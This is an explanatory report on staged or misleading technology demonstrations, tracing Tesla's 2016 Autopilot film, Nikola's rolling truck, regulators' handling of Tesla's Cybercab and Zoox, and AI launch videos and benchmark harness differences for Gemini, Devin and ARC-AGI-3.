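The film shows a Tesla Model X driving through city streets and along a highway, stopping at red lights and parking. It opens with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", that he is doing nothing and that the car is driving itself. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promoted the film on Twitter with the words "Tesla drives itself". The cars Tesla was selling had Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs a driver who is paying attention.

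In 2022 Ashok Elluswamy, the director of Tesla's Autopilot software, testified about the film under oath in a lawsuit brought by the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in a 2018 crash while using Autopilot. KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* reports his testimony that Tesla had chosen the route in advance, from a house in Menlo Park to its headquarters in Palo Alto, and had made a 3D map of it for the car. He said that drivers took over during test runs, and that the car hit a fence in Tesla's car park when the team tried to show it parking with nobody inside. Asked whether the film showed what a production car could do at the time, Elluswamy answered, "It does not." The reported testimony does not cover how Tesla edited the film.

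Elluswamy defended the film by saying it was meant "to portray what was possible to build into the system". Car makers often show prototypes, and Tesla could fairly have presented the film that way, but the caption was in the present tense and said the driver was there only for legal reasons. Bloomberg reported that Musk oversaw the wording himself, although he had told staff that Tesla would present the film as showing what the car would do in future (cited in Stumpf, 2023, *Elon Musk Personally Oversaw Staged Tesla Autopilot Video*).

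### How many attempts

Tesla reported 182 takeovers in 550 miles of testing in California in 2016. Stumpf calculates that Tesla drove 530 of those miles in the October days before the film's release, with a takeover about every 2.94 miles. Harris had pointed out the cluster in early 2017, in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, and suggested that Tesla was filming a promotional video. According to an article on Consumer Watchdog's website, Tesla drove 96% of the miles in three rainy days and was testing mainly to get footage for advertisements.

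If the route was ten miles long and takeovers came at random, about once every three miles, a run had about a 3% chance of finishing without one. But 530 miles is enough for 53 runs, which gives an 83% chance of at least one run without a takeover to publish. The estimate is crude, because some takeovers were probably precautions and the software may have improved over the weekend. Even so, Tesla could easily have made this film with a car that needed a takeover every three miles.

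In the same year Waymo reported 124 takeovers in 635,868 miles, or about one every 5,100 miles. The gap between the companies is smaller than it looks. Harris explains that Waymo's drivers took the wheel many thousands of times, but Waymo counted only those where its simulations showed the car would otherwise have done something unsafe. Despite the gap, a ten-mile film from either company would have looked much the same.

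Viewers of a staged demonstration usually lack this number, but here it was public within months, almost six years before Elluswamy's testimony came out. However, the filing left out the collision with the fence, perhaps because the reports cover only public roads. According to BloombergNEF, Tesla reported "no emergencies, accidents or collisions".

### What drivers believed

The best evidence on drivers' beliefs comes from surveys about Autopilot and similar driver-assistance systems by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers.

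*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers. Each driver heard two of five system names, chosen at random, and judged which activities would be safe while using a system with that name. The interviewers did not mention the makers or describe the systems. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of those asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six percent thought a nap would be fine, compared with 3% for the others.

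Each name got about 800 responses, so a 15-point gap is much too large to be chance. Because the names were assigned at random, the people who heard "Autopilot" were not unusually trusting. Consumer Watchdog's *Misconceptions about Tesla's Autopilot feature were found to be especially common* reports Tesla's objection that the survey did not sample its owners. That is a fair objection to using the 48% to estimate how many Tesla drivers are confused, but it does not explain why similar groups of people trusted one name more than four others.

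This survey is the closest the IIHS came to an experiment on marketing and over-trust, but it tested only the name "Autopilot". By 2018 some respondents would have known that Autopilot was Tesla's, and may have remembered news stories, Musk's tweets or the film. The 15-point difference therefore reflects both the name and what people already associated with it.

The IIHS later surveyed 200 regular users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 202 of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and 202 of Autopilot (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024, *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*). It found that 53% of Super Cruise users, 12% of ProPILOT Assist users and 42% of Autopilot users were comfortable treating their car as self-driving.

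Super Cruise owners over-trusted their system more than Tesla owners did, which suggests that Tesla's publicity was not the main cause of over-trust. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its television advertisements showed drivers clapping along to a song, according to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022). The IIHS thinks that both design and marketing probably contributed, but it cannot separate their effects because each system had its own design, advertisements and buyers. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, for example, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. Mueller and her colleagues warn that the results may not generalise for this reason.

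None of these surveys isolates the effect of Tesla's video. To do that, researchers would have to show it to a random half of a group and then ask everyone the same questions about what is safe. A third group could see the video without the caption, which might account for most of any effect. The surveys do show that a large minority of drivers held the belief that the caption encouraged, but not that they got it from the video.

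### A truck rolling downhill

Nikola, a start-up that planned to sell hydrogen and electric trucks, released a film in January 2018 that was worse evidence than Tesla's. Its founder, Trevor Milton, had unveiled a prototype, the Nikola One, in December 2016 and claimed that it worked, but it had no gears or motors. According to *The Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2023), the electronics company Philips wanted the truck for a commercial in 2017, so the crew took it to the top of a slope and let it roll down. Milton was angry that the first cut did not make the truck look as if it was driving. He asked for the spare footage and had an employee turn it into the film, titled "In Motion".

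Tesla's car drove itself for at least part of a prepared route. Nikola's film, which needed only one take, showed a truck rolling downhill. That looks the same whether or not the truck has a motor, so the film was no evidence that the truck could move under its own power.

Nikola's shares began trading in June 2020. Liejo Supoto, who owns a used-car dealership in Utah, had seen the film and bought $100,000 worth. "It was very convincing," he told Reinhard and Schaffer (2025), in *Trump's pardons wipe out payments to defrauded victims*. Nikola was briefly valued above Ford, although it had never produced a vehicle for sale. That September the investment firm Hindenburg Research, which was betting against the shares, revealed that the truck in the film had been rolling down a hill.

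A jury convicted Milton of securities and wire fraud in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison in December 2023. The film was only part of the case. *Trevor Milton Sentenced To Four Years In Prison For Securities Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, dates the start of the fraud to November 2019, nearly two years after the film appeared, and its end to September 2020. The fraud consisted mostly of what Milton told small investors on television, podcasts and social media. He said that the prototype had worked, that Nikola was making cheap hydrogen when it was making none, and that orders worth billions of dollars were binding when customers could cancel most of them. Prosecutors put investors' losses at more than $660 million.

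The United States attorney had called the sentence "a warning to start-up founders and corporate executives everywhere". In March 2025 President Trump pardoned Milton, who had not yet gone to prison. Milton and his wife had given more than $1.8 million to a Trump campaign fund less than a month before the 2024 election, Fortune (2025) reported. Milton said nobody had promised him anything. The judge had not yet ordered Milton to repay investors, so the pardon ended their claim to repayment. The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its own case. Milton kept a 4,700-acre ranch that he had been due to forfeit.

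In the simple model, Milton's sanction was severe until a politician pardoned him. Few founders can count on a pardon, so his case probably still deters others to some extent. Nikola agreed in 2021 to pay the SEC $125 million, but it later went bankrupt and the agency has collected $48.8 million.

### Why investors' law reached Milton and not Tesla

Investors who sue over a statement must show that it was false or misleading when made, and that the speaker knew this or was extremely reckless about it. Two Michigan pension and benefit funds tried to show this in a suit against Tesla and Musk. A federal judge dismissed the suit before trial in September 2024, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025).

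The judges read Musk's safety claims as comparing a driver who has the technology with one who does not, since Tesla stated that the driver must be fully attentive. Musk had called the system "capable of zero intervention drives", but he had also said that he still had to intervene. The judges treated several of his predicted dates as opinions, and the funds had not shown that he disbelieved them. Tesla had also repeatedly warned investors that the technology might take longer than planned, which made an intent to deceive harder to infer.

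Milton had made claims about an existing truck that anyone could check by looking under it. His executives had repeatedly warned him to be accurate, but he carried on. Prosecutors could also put those executives and their messages before a jury, whereas the pension funds had to rely on public statements and a few confidential witnesses.

The funds' suit covered statements from 2019 to 2023 and did not include the 2016 film. Investors have at most five years to bring such a claim, and the film was six years old when Elluswamy's testimony became public. The film would have made a stronger case than Musk's forecasts in one respect, because its caption described the present. But Tesla could have answered that the car in the film was driving itself, and no court in that case decided the point.

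*Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals* (Ruscoe, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Tesla was asking a court to dismiss a newer investor case. *Tesla Drivers Urge 9th Circ. To Preserve False Ad Class* (Chiem, 2026) reports that California drivers were meanwhile defending their right to sue as a group over Tesla's advertising. These drivers bought cars rather than shares, so Tesla's warnings to shareholders may help it less against them.

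### California's advertising case

California's DMV had a different kind of power over Tesla, which needs the department's licences to make and sell cars in the state. In November 2023 the DMV filed accusations against both licences over the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability, and over a line that appeared on Tesla's website from May 2021 onwards about trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". That line made much the same claim as the film's caption, though the accusations did not target the film.

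Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had done nothing, and that the company had relied on this "implicit approval", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). It also claimed a constitutional right to free speech. In the earlier model, a regulator that stays silent loses its reputation with other companies. Here the DMV's silence also gave Tesla a legal argument, which failed.

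An administrative judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and in November proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and sales licences for 30 days. The DMV accepted the findings on 16 December but reduced the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name Autopilot before the sales suspension took effect. Tesla had already added "Supervised" to the name Full Self-Driving. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, published on 17 February 2026, announced that Tesla had stopped using Autopilot in its California marketing and would keep its licence.

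The California DMV had taken Uber's test cars off the road in a week, but Tesla complied only 27 months after the department's accusation and more than nine years after first using the name Full Self-Driving. The threat of a month without sales in the country's largest car market did eventually work, since losing those sales would have cost Tesla far more than a new label. But Tesla paid no penalty for the years in between. It also sued to overturn the ruling in a complaint dated 13 February, arguing that the DMV had never proved that consumers were confused, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*.

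### A robotaxi with a driver

In the month of the hearing, Tesla launched a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company called it a robotaxi service, but every car has a human driver who uses the supervised software, according to Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits*. EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026) reports that the service runs on a charter permit, the kind limousine companies hold. California does not require an autonomous-vehicle permit because the driver is supposed to be in control throughout. The charter permit covers only vehicles with human drivers, according to ABC7 News' *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*, so it would not cover Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel.

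In 2025 Tesla reported no autonomous test miles in California for the sixth year in a row, and by February 2026 it had not applied for any permit beyond the basic one for testing with a person at the wheel. It had reported 562 miles in total since 2016, nearly all from the year of the film. The DMV had proposed requiring 50,000 miles before a company could test without a driver. Musk has often suggested that California's rules are holding up a driverless service there, but Bryant Walker Smith, who has advised the DMV, told Reuters that regulators were ready and Tesla was not.

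Tesla can report zero miles even if its software drives in California, because the reports leave out any system that needs constant supervision (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*, 2026). Tesla's customers and its Bay Area drivers may cover a great distance with the software, and Tesla can learn from all of that driving. But because Tesla classes the software as driver assistance, the public gets no takeover figures like those that made it possible to judge the 2016 film.

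Tesla objected to the proposed rules, questioning the need for test miles on California's own roads and calling the reporting requirements too burdensome. The complaint about mileage has some basis, since Tesla has millions of cars elsewhere and miles driven in Arizona, for example, are also evidence. It would be more persuasive if Tesla published comparable figures from those places.

### Waymo's crash record

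Waymo took the slower route, reporting more than 13 million test miles in California and obtaining seven approvals between 2014 and 2023, when it began charging for driverless rides there. In August 2026 it got permission to expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and to start in Sacramento and San Diego, according to *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

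Waymo also publishes evidence that a film cannot provide. It compares how often its driverless cars crash with how often human drivers do, and the results have favoured Waymo. The comparison covers ordinary trips, good and bad, so there is much less reason to worry that the company has picked only the good ones. Federal rules also require Waymo to report its crashes, and omissions can lead to fines, as they did for Cruise.

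But Waymo makes these comparisons itself. Human drivers do not report every minor crash, and they drive in places and weather that Waymo may avoid, so an analyst has to adjust the human figures first. Reasonable adjustments can differ, and Waymo has an interest in the outcome, so the comparisons would be more convincing if an outside team made them using the same data.

The record also provides much stronger evidence about injuries than about deaths, which are far rarer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse than human drivers. An average over past trips reveals little about situations the cars have rarely encountered.

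## Tesla's Cybercab and Zoox: cars without steering wheels under federal rules

California decides whether Tesla may carry passengers there without a driver, but federal safety standards govern how companies build cars for the whole country. Many of those standards are meant for cars with human drivers. One requires a foot control for the brakes, and others require windscreen wipers and mirrors.

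Two companies have built robotaxis with no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox, which Amazon owns, declared in 2022 that its vehicle met federal safety standards. After a dispute with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, it applied for an exemption. Tesla made the same declaration about its two-seat Cybercab and began charging for rides in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an investigation that day.

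### Self-certification and exemptions

Car makers in the United States certify their own vehicles, so no official approves a new car before it goes on sale, and NHTSA checks compliance only afterwards. NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc*, a list of questions the agency sent the company in September 2022, quotes the law behind this. Nobody may sell a vehicle or introduce it into interstate commerce unless it meets all applicable standards and has a certificate. It is also illegal to issue a certificate if, taking reasonable care, the issuer has reason to know that it is false or misleading in an important respect. The manufacturer does not have to send NHTSA its evidence, and it may rely on simulation or engineering judgement as well as physical tests.

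A car with no brake pedal can comply if the rule about foot controls is not "applicable" to a car without a driver. Otherwise, its certificate is wrong.

A company can avoid this question by applying for an exemption. According to WardsAuto, the company has to show with test results and technical details that its vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies, and that complying would prevent sales. An exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla told shareholders in July that its Texas factory could build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, so at that rate an exemption would cover about a week's output.

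### Zoox's argument

Zoox certified its vehicle as a passenger car on 30 June 2022. When NHTSA questioned the company that September, it quoted the standard that every vehicle "shall have" wipers. It also quoted a Zoox social media post, which said that wipers help people see out in the rain and added, "Zoox isn't a car so it doesn't have that issue."

Zoox gave a much better defence in its formal reply, pointing out that the law defines a safety standard as a minimum standard of performance (Zoox, 2022). On this view, the brake standard exists to make cars stop quickly, and the pedal is only the means its drafters had in mind. Where a standard seemed to require particular hardware, Zoox looked at the safety purpose behind it. It tested its vehicle against 20 standards using NHTSA's own procedures, four using those procedures with minor changes, and three using its own procedures for applying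 the controls.

Zoox also cited cases in which NHTSA had read its standards flexibly. In 1999 a manufacturer asked about a hybrid car whose engine stopped and restarted by itself, which one standard, read literally, did not allow. NHTSA replied that it would rewrite the standard and, until then, interpret it to permit the car. In 2016 NHTSA accepted that a standard requiring the brake "to be depressed" did not require a driver's foot to press it.

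These letters are the best support for Zoox's reading, but in both cases NHTSA did the interpreting, whereas Zoox certified its vehicle on its own interpretation before NHTSA agreed. It is also easier to read the brake standard as a requirement about stopping distance than to read a rule that every vehicle shall have wipers as a requirement about something else.

### From inspection to permission

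NHTSA opened an audit on 3 March 2023, eight months after the certification. NHTSA (2023) said it was particularly concerned about the test procedures that Zoox had developed itself and about Zoox's decisions that some standards did not apply. In 2024, three NHTSA employees went to a Zoox site in Las Vegas with calipers, a ruler, scales and masking tape. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that they found apparent noncompliance with eight standards, and that Nevada's DMV took no action over the findings. NHTSA sent Zoox the inspection report in December 2024.

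Axios describes a stand-off of about two years, though almost three years passed between the certification and Zoox's application for an exemption in June 2025. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), Zoox maintained that its reading had been "reasonable and logical". It wrote that it was applying to resolve the matter and expected to keep its robotaxis on the road in the meantime.

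In August 2025 NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption for demonstrations, on condition that the company remove or cover every statement that its vehicles met the standards. Until that April, only foreign-built vehicles had been eligible for this type of exemption, so Zoox could not have used it in 2022. Zoox could have applied for the ordinary commercial exemption, and NHTSA (2025) called it "an outlier in the industry" for certifying its vehicles instead. The agency closed the audit, which by then covered 64 vehicles, on the day it granted the exemption, and mentioned no fine in its closing document.

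The commercial exemption followed on 31 July 2026 and excuses Zoox from parts of eight standards for two years. NHTSA (2026) attached a condition that lets the agency authorise operations in stages as the technology matures. Zoox could then build up to 2,500 vehicles a year and charge for rides, starting in Las Vegas in August, according to Vimal (2026).

Zoox was not fined for its certification, but it waited four years after certifying for the right to charge passengers. Applying for an exemption at the start might not have been much quicker, since NHTSA did not simplify the process until 2025.

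### What NHTSA is asking Tesla

Tesla started with a small launch for invited shareholders and friendly influencers, who reportedly had to sign non-disclosure agreements, according to Electrek. It then opened rides more broadly through its app. Tesla had told NHTSA that the cars met all applicable standards and that it planned to add more cars and locations.

NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), which opened audit AQ26002, covers an estimated 1,000 cars, although only a small number entered service that day. The agency is examining the process and technical data behind Tesla's certificate, particularly how far the certificate depended on Tesla's judgment that some standards did not apply to the Cybercab.

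A week later NHTSA sent Tesla 21 detailed requests, to be answered under oath. Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026) describes the main ones:

- whether a person can drive the car with temporarily attached controls, and whether Tesla relied on such controls to certify it
- if so, how removing them fits with the ban on disabling required safety equipment
- which requirements Tesla decided did not apply, and why
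- any sign that the cars fail a standard, including results from tests that Tesla considered invalid
- how a car with no pedal meets the rule that a foot control must activate the brakes

Tesla had until 30 September to answer. It asked for eight more weeks and received about four. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla did reply, but the public version is one sentence declaring the whole file confidential. Outsiders therefore do not know Tesla's legal argument. Zoox also withheld many of its detailed answers in 2022, but it left its legal argument public.

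| | Zoox | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Audit opened | 8 months after certification | On the day paid rides began |
| Vehicles covered | 1, later 64 | About 1,000 |
| Public answer to NHTSA | Legal argument, with details withheld | One sentence |
| Exemption | Applied June 2025 | None sought |
| Paid rides | From August 2026 | From 3 September 2026 |
| Federal limit on numbers | 2,500 a year | None unless NHTSA objects |

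### Why this is a dispute and not yet a breach

Otto drove in Nevada without a permit that the state's rules plainly required. The Cybercab is a harder case. Stan (2026) points out in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* that every manufacturer normally self-certifies, but that it is an open question whether self-certification can cover a car without the controls that the standards mention.

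Tesla could argue, as Zoox did, that the purpose of a standard matters more than its wording. It could also cite NHTSA's definition of a driver as the person sitting immediately behind the steering control. Nobody fits that definition in a car without a steering control, so a rule about what the driver must be able to reach protects nobody. Or Tesla may have tested the car with temporary controls and then removed them. NHTSA raised this possibility in its requests but did not establish that it happened.

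The evidence against Tesla is strongest on the brakes. In its requests, NHTSA reminded the company that a manufacturer cannot certify that a car meets the brake standard unless the car has a foot-operated brake. The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles* reports that in June 2026 the government proposed to drop that requirement for cars that only software can drive, while keeping the limits on stopping distance. The proposal would have little point if the requirement did not already apply to such cars. The judge in Raphael Pirker's drone case drew a similar inference from Congress's order to write a drone rule.

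Still, NHTSA has not found that Tesla broke the law, and Zoox's exemption ended its dispute before a court could settle the question.

### Tesla's bet

Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* describes Tesla as betting that its reading of the rules will survive the audit, or that Washington will change them before the disagreement matters. NHTSA is rewriting standards, including those on brakes, wipers, lighting and mirrors, and said in July that individual exemptions might no longer be necessary once it had finished. Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, told investors that the company had been open with NHTSA about the Cybercab for years, and said, "I feel like we have a partner there".

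In April 2026, *Tesla Found a Way to Mass Produce Its Robotaxi*, on the Tesla enthusiast site Tesla North, reported that the company had designed the car to meet updated standards. But the updates that would excuse the Cybercab from having a brake pedal had not taken effect then, and still had not by early December. When NHTSA announced the audit, it said that until it completes the new rules, "existing standards remain in force". Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, added that "we need to ensure that all of our laws are followed".

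In the Zoox case, NHTSA's inspection report came 21 months after it opened the audit. At that pace, Tesla's report would arrive in June 2028. Morrison expects the first final rules much sooner, according to *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. By 3 December NHTSA had proposed changes to six standards and planned more. A car has to meet every standard that applies to it, so a new brake rule alone would not settle Tesla's case. The Cybercab has no mirrors, and judging by NHTSA's list in July, the proposal on mirrors had probably not appeared yet.

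The possible fine matters less as Tesla builds more cars. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) reports that $139 million is at stake. If that is the most Tesla could pay, it comes to $139,000 per car for the 1,000 cars in the audit, more than four times the Cybercab's price of $29,990, but about $1,100 per car for 125,000 cars.

A recall would be a much bigger threat, because Tesla can fix faulty software remotely but would have to rebuild a car to add a pedal. In July NHTSA announced a rule that allows exemptions to cover vehicles a company has already built, so if Tesla loses the argument, it could apply late, as Zoox did. The 1,000 cars would fit under the yearly limit, but a fleet of 20,000 would not.

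Tesla opened the service in Dallas in November, planned to start in Miami on 10 December, and already had Nevada's approval for up to 5,000 cars around Las Vegas. In mid-November it invited selected customers to buy a Cybercab for personal use, with a $3,600 yearly subscription for the self-driving features, according to *Tesla invites select customers to order their own driverless Cybercab* (Cabral, 2026). Zoox had reassured NHTSA that it would keep every vehicle under its own control and could fix any problem quickly. Tesla would lose some of that control over cars it sold, and their owners, like Uber's riders, would complain if an official took the product away.

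### What the rules leave out

None of this tests whether either company's software drives well. In its decision on Zoox, NHTSA said that it has no performance requirements for a system that replaces the human driver, and that it could not demand a higher level of safety when deciding on an exemption. Rob Grant, a former Cruise executive, told Axios that this would help Tesla certify its own cars, because the quality of the driving system is not central to meeting the standards.

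So the audit's result will not show how well Tesla's system drives. The company's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, told shareholders in July that its robotaxi service had "zero notable incidents" across six cities. Tesla decides what counts as notable, just as it chose what its 2016 film showed. NHTSA is paying for a three-year, $5 million project to develop the first standards for how automated vehicles drive. It has run pilot tests at a mock junction with several companies, which it has not named.

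### What other manufacturers would learn

General Motors, by contrast, ended work on the Origin, its own vehicle without manual controls, and cited regulatory uncertainty as one reason, according to CBT News. Robomart, which wants to run a small driverless vehicle, was still waiting in July for a decision on its exemption application.

If NHTSA finds that the Cybercab violates the standards and takes it off the road, these companies will have good reason to think they were right to be cautious. A fine alone would give them less reason, since a large manufacturer could treat it as a cost of starting early.

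If instead the new rules arrive first and NHTSA quietly closes the audit, as it closed Zoox's, rivals could not tell whether the agency had been lenient or slow. Either way, they would learn that a company that expects a rule to change soon can act as if it already has. This would mainly help companies that can afford to build a thousand cars before they know whether the cars are legal. General Motors could have afforded that too, and it would have reason to regret giving up.

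NHTSA might also accept Tesla's reading. That would reveal more about the law than about the agency's willingness to enforce it. It would also mean that Zoox had accepted a limit of 2,500 vehicles a year unnecessarily. But rivals could not copy Tesla's argument unless NHTSA published its reasoning, because Tesla's answer is secret.

NHTSA had announced no decision by 3 December, five weeks after Tesla's reply. Rivals can infer very little from that, since the agency took four months after Zoox's reply to open an audit. If the new standards do arrive, they will free Zoox from its limit as well. The main disadvantage to Zoox of having applied for permission would then be the time it spent under the limit while Tesla built without one.

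## AI product demonstrations: videos, benchmarks and checkable results

Tesla had to answer NHTSA's questions about the Cybercab under oath. Companies that launch AI models rarely face anything like that, so outsiders depend on what they can check themselves. They can check almost nothing in an edited video. If the model was scored on another organization's test, they can at least find out who chose the questions and under what conditions the model answered them. They have to take very little on trust when the result is a mathematical proof that a computer can verify.

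### Google's Gemini film

Google introduced its Gemini model on 6 December 2023 with a video in which the model seemed to watch a pair of hands and talk about them aloud. In the video, it described a drawing as the artist added each line and explained a disappearing-coin trick.

Google's team had given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts, and the model had replied in text. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg first reported this, and Google then confirmed it, according to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*. The team edited together the successful responses, according to the trade magazine Assembly, and left out some of the prompts, according to *Google’s Multimodal Challenger*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In one scene, a hand silently makes three gestures and Gemini recognises rock, paper, scissors. But Google's write-up shows that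 the team gave the model all three gestures together and added a hint that it was a game.

Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice-president, defended the film as "completely real" because the prompts and responses were real, Fortune (2023) reported. Her claim was true only of the words, so the film was decent evidence that Gemini could interpret pictures, at least when someone picked the frames and worded the question well. It was no evidence that the model could follow live speech or video, the ability that had impressed people. A writer at TechCrunch admitted that watching the film had weakened their doubts about whether Google could compete.

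Google had disclosed some of this. According to the law firm Kelley Drye, the film opened with the words "Sequences shortened throughout", and viewers could read a fuller note by clicking "more" in the description below it. The National Advertising Division, an American advertising watchdog, later asked whether the film accurately showed how Gemini responds to voice and video. According to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024), Google agreed in September 2024 to remove the film from search results, and the watchdog closed the matter without ruling on the merits. This was nine months after the launch, and Google paid no fine.

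In the spring of 2025, Google began offering the ability shown in the film, letting people point a phone camera at something and talk to Gemini about it live.

### Devin's freelance job

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition launched Devin, a coding agent (a program that plans and carries out software tasks by itself). Wu (2024) wrote in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* that Devin could do real jobs on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Futurism's *Blame Devin* reports that the accompanying video claimed Devin could "make money taking on messy tasks" there.

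A software engineer, Carl Brown, criticized the film in detail on YouTube the next month. The client had asked for instructions on setting up a piece of software, and Devin wrote code instead. The software's documentation already contained the instructions. Devin appeared to be fixing bugs in the original software, but some of the files it fixed were not part of that software, so Brown inferred that it was fixing its own mistakes. The person who had posted the job backed Brown, according to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*.

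The film showed only a success, but Wu's launch post also included a much better guide to Devin's reliability. Cognition had tested Devin on a quarter of SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs and requests from open-source projects, and it resolved 13.86% of the tasks it was given without help. That was a large advance on the best earlier system, which had resolved 1.96%, but Devin still failed about six times in seven.

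Three programmers at the research company Answer.AI then gave Devin 20 of their own tasks. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) reports three successes, 14 failures and three inconclusive results. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 3% to 38%, which includes the benchmark figure. The match is partly luck, since the tasks were different and several depended on nbdev, a programming tool that Answer.AI relies on and Devin could not use properly. Still, the benchmark was a much better guide than the film to how Devin did on these tasks.

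None of this held Cognition back for long. On 3 December 2026 the company announced that investors had valued it at $78 billion, three times the figure in May (Rojas, 2026, *Cognition raises over $3 billion, triples valuation to $78 billion*). Cognition (2026) puts its revenue at an annual rate of more than $1.4 billion, and its customers include the bank Citi, which has deployed Devin across 14,000 engineers. The company also reports that the number of Devin's code changes that go into use each day has risen 95% since September, but that figure again leaves out the changes that customers rejected. The revenue is better evidence that Devin works, because large companies can test it themselves and are paying for it.

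### Tesla's robot bartenders

Tesla unveiled the Cybercab in October 2024 at a party in a California film studio, where its Optimus humanoid robots walked among the guests, poured drinks and chatted. Elon Musk introduced the robots without mentioning that people were helping to operate them, though one robot told a guest that it was "assisted by a human". Bloomberg reported within days that the robots had walked using their own software but that Tesla staff had remotely controlled much of what else they did.

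The party was live, so nobody could edit or reshoot it, and guests could talk to the robots themselves. But a live audience does not rule out remote control, and guests could not see the operators. What they saw was good evidence that Optimus had capable hands and could balance in a crowd, but almost none that its software could tend a bar.

Tesla's shares fell by nearly 9% the day after the Optimus party, though commentators mostly blamed the lack of detail about the Cybercab. Musk had been more open that January, when he posted a film of Optimus folding a shirt and then added that it could not yet do this autonomously. Three weeks after the party, another company, Physical Intelligence, published films of robots folding laundry autonomously. Those were company films too, but they make it hard to treat the party as a sign that robots could not yet do such work.

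### Two scores for one model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and companies now quote benchmark results in nearly every launch. Benchmarks improve on videos because a score counts failures as well as successes, but the score depends on how the tester connects the model to the test.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games that come without instructions. A player must work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score compares the number of actions a model uses with the number people need. People can solve all of the games. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 has two correct scores from the non-profit ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. ARC Prize listed the model at 100% in November 2026, and it also measured the Astra version at 70.3%, a figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

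The difference is in the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the problem as its engineers saw it in July. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the oldest part dropped out.

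In September ARC Prize reported results from a second harness, the provider adapter. It lets the model keep its earlier reasoning, and it condenses a long record instead of cutting off the beginning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores from both harnesses for the model that OpenAI launched that month.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
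| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |

The last row combines ARC Prize's listed score for Anthropic's model, which presumably comes from an adapter, with the standard score that Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). If so, OpenAI's model leads with the adapter and Anthropic's leads without it, so each company could truthfully advertise that it was ahead.

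ARC Prize treats the two harnesses as measuring different things. The standard one measures what a model can do through a plain interface that is the same for everybody, and the adapter measures what it can do with the memory features its developer built for it. The adapter's higher score is more relevant to a business that uses OpenAI's tools as OpenAI recommends, because its setup will be close to the adapter. The standard harness is arguably better for comparing models on equal terms, and ARC Prize defended it on those grounds, The Decoder reported. Even that is disputable, because a plain interface puts a model at a greater disadvantage if its developer trained it to rely on its own earlier reasoning.

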